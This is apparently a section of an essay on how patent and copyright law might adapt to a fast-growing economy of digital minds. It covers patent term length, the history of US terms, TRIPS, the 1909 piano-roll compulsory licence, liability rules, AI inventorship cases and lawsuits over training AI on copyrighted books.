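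But copying would speed up too. Many companies manage without patents today because imitators are slow. Scherer cites a survey in which 25 British companies expected to cut research spending by only 8% if they had to license all their patents at reasonable royalties. In another survey, 100 American companies said about 14% of their inventions had depended on patents. The first company to sell a product has time to build a reputation and lower its costs before rivals catch up. If digital rivals could copy the product overnight, the first company would lose much of that advantage, and more inventions might need protection.

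According to *A Minimum Optimal Patent Term*, lengthening a very short patent term can make the patent expire sooner, because inventors start earlier. Suppose a company would invent something in 2040 if patents lasted five years, but in 2034 if they lasted ten. The ten-year patent would expire in 2044, a year before the five-year one. Above a certain length, a longer term delays expiry, and the usual conflict between inventors and users returns.

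High interest rates may be the strongest reason to shorten patents in a fast economy. At Scherer's assumed rate of 12% a year, the first 20 years of a constant income are worth about 90% as much as the same income forever. If interest rates in Hanson's em economy matched its monthly doublings, the first year would be worth 99.98% as much as the income forever. A one-year patent would then reward the inventor almost as well as a 20-year one. This would not hold for an invention whose profits grew as fast as the economy, because each later year would be worth as much as the first.

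Even for human inventors, there is little evidence on how research spending responds to the patent term. Budish and colleagues conclude that almost half a century of research has produced "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on the question. Studies of stronger patent laws in Japan, of drug patents in 26 countries and of patent reforms in 60 countries found no increase in research by domestic companies. But companies develop products for a world market, so a change in one country's law may have too small an effect to measure. Another study implied that one more year of protection would raise patent filings by 66%, but the estimate is probably that high because companies timed their applications to benefit from the new law.

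### How the terms grew

In 1624, England's Statute of Monopolies banned most royal monopolies but allowed patents of up to 14 years for new inventions. Historians often trace the 14 years to two seven-year apprenticeships, long enough for an inventor to train two sets of workers. Britain's first copyright act, in 1710, also used 14 years, and the United States used the same number for both patents and copyrights in 1790.

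| Act of Congress | Patents | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 14 years | 14 years, renewable once |
| 1831 | | 28 years, renewable for 14 |
| 1861 | 17 years | |
| 1909 | | 28 years, renewable for 28 |
| 1976 | | Author's life plus 50 years |
| 1994 | 20 years from the application | |
| 1998 | | Author's life plus 70 years |

The length of the original patent term has changed, but legislators still give nearly every invention the same number of calendar years, whether it is a drug or a phone app. Arditti (1966), in *A Word on Optimal Patent Life*, proposed giving each inventor just enough time to make the research worthwhile. Legislators have done this only in special cases, such as by granting extra years for medicines that spend a long time in trials.

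The terms have grown partly because owners are better organised than users. Suppose a longer copyright would bring ten companies $100 million each and cost 250 million people $8 each. The public would lose twice as much as the companies gained, but each company could afford a team of lobbyists, and hardly anyone would write to Congress about $8. Disney and other owners lobbied for 20 more years of copyright, and in 1998 Congress granted them for existing works as well as new ones. Some of the existing works were by dead authors, so the longer term could not encourage those authors to write more.

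Eric Eldred, who published old books online, challenged the extension. He argued that the US Constitution, which lets Congress protect works for "limited Times", did not allow it to extend existing copyrights. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected his argument by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that a longer limit is still a limit and that Congress could reasonably want to match Europe's term. It also noted that Congress had applied its earlier extensions to existing works, so those extensions helped justify the new one. Justice Stephen Breyer calculated in his dissent that the new term was worth more than 99.8% of a perpetual copyright.

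The other reason is treaties. Under TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, members must offer patents of at least 20 years and, for most works, copyright of at least the author's life plus 50. They also may not discriminate between fields of technology, so a country could not give software a five-year patent. A country that breaks the rules risks trade sanctions.

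TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, is slow to change. In 2005 members agreed on an amendment to help poor countries import cheap medicines, but it took effect only in 2017, after two-thirds of them had accepted it. A country can leave the WTO with six months' notice, but it would also lose its trading rights under WTO agreements. The United States is also bound by its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, which requires copyright to last for the author's life plus 70 years.

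Owners don't always succeed in keeping or extending their rights. Congress has not extended copyright again since 1998, and the first publicly released Mickey Mouse films came out of copyright in 2024. According to the foreword to Penrose's *The Economics of the International Patent System* (1951), England and Germany nearly abolished patents in the nineteenth century, and the Netherlands did so for a time. The Dutch went without patents from 1869 until 1912, and brought them back partly because other countries in an earlier patent treaty objected to Dutch companies copying their inventions.

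### A 20-year patent in a two-year era

Today's economy doubles about 1.3 times during a 20-year patent, while Hanson's em economy would double that many times in 40 days. If the em era lasted two years, roughly nine in ten of the patents in force at the start would still be in force at the end if their owners kept paying the fees.

Most 20,000-year patents would be worthless long before they expired. Patent offices charge renewal fees, and owners stop paying when a patent is no longer worth the money. The law professor Kimberly Moore found that about 54% of the American patents issued in 1991 lapsed early because their owners stopped paying. *Patent Protection*, a study of patents in West Germany from 1953 to 1988, used renewals to estimate what patents were worth in four fields, including computers and pharmaceuticals. It found that owners had finished learning what an invention was worth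 within six years and that inventions became obsolete quickly.

Yet the few valuable patents could matter a great deal. Whoever held the patent on the software that runs ems could demand payment from nearly the whole economy. James Watt had comparable power over steam engines. Parliament extended his 1769 patent until 1800, and he and his partner used it against Jonathan Hornblower, who had designed his own improved engine.

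Renewal fees also follow the calendar. In the United States the first is due three and a half years after a patent is granted, so the em era would end before even an owner who received a patent on its first day had to decide whether to renew it. The US patent office takes more than two years on average to decide an application, although applicants can pay for a decision within about a year. Most patents on em-era inventions would therefore be granted after the era had ended, while patents from the human era would apply throughout it.

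However, slow courts would weaken the old patents. Kieff (2007), in *Removing Property from Intellectual Property*, estimates that a patent case takes three to five years to try and another two or three on appeal. An em company that ignored a patent could be gone before the verdict. Owners would need emergency court orders, or software that automatically blocked unlicensed use, and ems would then have to wait for a human judge to rule on whether the block was lawful.

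A legislature could respond without breaking the TRIPS treaty by charging weekly renewal fees that rise steeply. Owners would then give up patents that earned little, though other countries might object if the fees were high enough to defeat the treaty's purpose.

### Piano rolls

In the early twentieth century, American courts and Congress adapted copyright to the player piano, an earlier machine that copied human work. It plays a tune automatically from holes punched in a paper roll. By 1902 Americans owned more than 70,000 player pianos, and manufacturers were making at least a million rolls a year, usually without paying the composers.

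White-Smith, a music publisher, sued the Apollo Company over piano rolls of two songs that White-Smith had published. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled for Apollo. It held that a copy of a song had to be something people could read, and even skilled musicians did not read piano rolls. The judges acknowledged that manufacturers were profiting from composers' work but said that Congress would have to change the law.

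Congress did so in just over a year. It could have given composers full control over recordings, but one manufacturer, the Aeolian Company, had already signed up dozens of publishers and might have monopolised the business. The Copyright Act of 1909 therefore created a *compulsory licence*. Once a composer had allowed one recording of a song, anyone else could record it without permission by paying two cents a copy.

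This quick adaptation became a lasting rule. The fee stayed at two cents until 1978, although prices had risen about sevenfold. Record companies had built their business on cheap songs and had little reason to want a change. Almost nobody buys piano rolls now, but musicians still rely on the licence from the 1909 compromise to record each other's songs, and in 2018 Congress adapted it for music streaming.

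### Paying instead of asking permission

Hanson suggests that ems might promote innovation better by changing patents "from property to liability". The distinction comes from *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972). Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants something must buy it from its owner at a price the owner accepts. Under a *liability rule*, they can take it without the owner's consent if they pay a price set by a court or other public body. For example, a homeowner can refuse to sell to a neighbour, but cannot refuse when the government takes the house for a road and pays its assessed value. The licence for recording songs is a liability rule.

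The argument for liability is strongest when a product needs many permissions. Suppose an em company wants to build a computer that uses 50 patents, and each negotiation has a 99% chance of success. Its chance of getting all 50 permissions is about 61%. Each owner may also hold out for too much, because the company can't build the computer without that owner's patent. If the computer would earn $100 million and each owner demanded $3 million, the company would abandon it. If a court set each fee at $1 million, the company would build it and the owners would share $50 million. If courts set the fees, old patents would raise prices during the em era but could not stop anyone from using an invention.

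In *Rah Efficient IP*, Hanson compares today's patents with farmland before barbed wire, when fencing out animals cost too much for land ownership to work well. He expects better technology to make rights in ideas cheaper to enforce. Owners might sell access to large bundles of related inventions, and auditors might check a random sample of users instead of charging for every use. He doesn't claim to know what form the rights will take, and he sees only a weak tendency for economies to adopt more efficient institutions.

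One objection is that courts may set the wrong price. Rob Merges argued that companies can correct a badly allocated property right by bargaining, but that a bad official price tends to persist. Lemley (2012), in *Contracting Around Liability Rules*, replies that companies also bargain around official prices. *Super-Statutory Contracting* describes copyright owners who did so to get more protection than the law gave them. But the two-cent fee gives Merges some support, because a manufacturer legally entitled to pay two cents had no reason to agree to more.

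Kieff objects that a liability rule can hurt small companies. Suppose a start-up invents a chip that would be worth $10 million to a large manufacturer, and a court would probably award $2 million for using it. Under a property rule the manufacturer must negotiate, but under a liability rule it can use the chip, wait for a lawsuit and perhaps wear the start-up down with legal costs. A related argument on Jotwell, a site where law professors review new work, is that the choice between the rules should depend mainly on how they affect investment before an invention exists, not on the cost of bargaining afterwards.

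American patent law has already moved partway towards liability. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court ended the practice of almost automatically ordering infringers to stop using a patent. Kieff thinks such changes left the patent system with almost no property rules. That seems exaggerated, since the law professor Christopher Seaman found that trial courts still granted about three-quarters of requests for permanent orders. They mostly refused owners who made no products of their own.

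One argument for liability rules is that licences take too long to negotiate. Fast digital actors would weaken it, because their software could negotiate 50 licences in a second. The other argument is that owners can hold out for too much, and faster bargaining would not prevent that. A country that switched to liability rules by letting everyone use every patent for a fee would probably break the TRIPS treaty. TRIPS lets governments authorise use without the owner's consent, but officials must consider each case on its merits, and the user must normally try to negotiate first.

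### AI authors and inventors

American law does not let an AI system be an author or an inventor. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture that he said his AI system had made by itself. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that the author must be human. The court noted that the Copyright Act ties the length of protection to the author's lifetime and lets a surviving spouse inherit the copyright, provisions that make no sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

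An em would be harder to classify, because it would think like a human author but might never die. If courts accepted it as a human author, a copyright lasting for its life plus 70 years might never expire.

People can still claim copyright in what they add to AI-generated work, for example by editing it. The Copyright Office said in January 2025 that typing instructions into today's systems is not enough by itself, because the user has too little control over the result.

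Thaler lost a similar case over patents in 2022, when another appeals court held that an inventor must be a natural person. In February 2024 the patent office issued guidance on inventions that a person and an AI system had worked on together. It required the person to have contributed significantly to the invention, using a test designed for human co-inventors. The office withdrew that guidance 21 months later, in November 2025, and told examiners to treat AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. A person must still have *conceived* the invention, meaning formed a definite idea of the complete invention.

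The patent office normally presumes that the people named on an application are the inventors. A company whose agents produced 1,000 inventions a day could ask an employee to read a summary of each and sign the forms. That might satisfy an examiner, but a rival could later ask a court to cancel a patent because the employee had conceived nothing.

### Training on copyrighted works

Developers train AI models on huge numbers of books, articles and pictures, most of them under copyright. American law allows some copying without permission as *fair use*. Courts consider, among other things, whether the new use has a different purpose and whether it harms the market for the original.

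In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case three authors had brought over the training of Claude. He called the training "exceedingly transformative" and held that it was fair use, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, cut off their bindings and scan them, but he found that the company had broken the law by keeping pirated copies. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* reports that there were more than 7 million pirated copies and that damages at trial could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars.

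Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and a judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026) reports that the settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. The Los Angeles Times says some 350 authors opted out, hoping to win more on their own.

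Anthropic's settlement payment covered piracy rather than training. A developer that buys one copy of each book can still rely on Alsup's fair use ruling, and every copy of the resulting model can use what it learned. Anthropic's deputy general counsel said in a statement quoted by The Indian Express that the ruling "remains the law today". The ruling still stands, but a trial judge's decision doesn't bind other judges, and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review it.

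Other judges have disagreed on important points. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the authors suing it had produced too little evidence. He thought training without permission would often be illegal, because AI systems could flood the market with competing works. Earlier that year another judge had ruled against Ross Intelligence, which copied summaries from a legal database to build a competing search tool. Ross's system did not generate text, so the case may have little bearing on chatbots. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics.

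Chhabria's argument would be stronger for fast digital actors. A human who learns from a novelist's books might write one competing novel a year, while a company could run a million copies of a model trained on the same books, each writing a novel a day.

### Which answers are attracting investment

The idea that training is fair use has the most money behind it, because AI companies have built their main products on it. If higher courts rejected it, the companies would have to pay for licences or retrain their models. They could lobby Congress to protect their position, much as the baseball clubs did after 1922. Dickinson and Frazier warn that early statutes create groups with an interest in keeping them. A court ruling can also create such groups, even before an appeals court confirms it.

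Some copyright owners already license their work to AI companies. In 2024 News Corp signed a deal with OpenAI that was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Publishers that come to depend on such payments will defend any rule that requires AI companies to make them. The deals may also influence the law, because owners can cite them as evidence that unlicensed training harms a licensing market. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected this argument as a reason to deny fair use, but the Copyright Office accepted a version of it in a draft report in May 2025.

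Companies are coming to rely, less visibly, on the patent office's view of AI as a tool. When a company names an employee as the inventor of something its AI system largely designed, it gains a patent that a stricter inventorship test could invalidate. An application filed in October 2026 could lead to a patent that lasts until October 2046, and its owner would have reason to oppose such a test until then.

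The rule that authors must be human has some support from organised workers. In 2023, Hollywood writers won a contract that bars studios from treating AI-generated text as a writer's work. Film companies that want copyright in their films also have a reason to keep employing people, though they might prefer to change the rule once AI systems can make a whole film.

Since 1988, British copyright law has given 50 years of protection to works that a computer generates without a human author. The rights belong to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the work. Few companies seem to have relied on this rule, and in December 2024 the government asked the public whether to abolish it.
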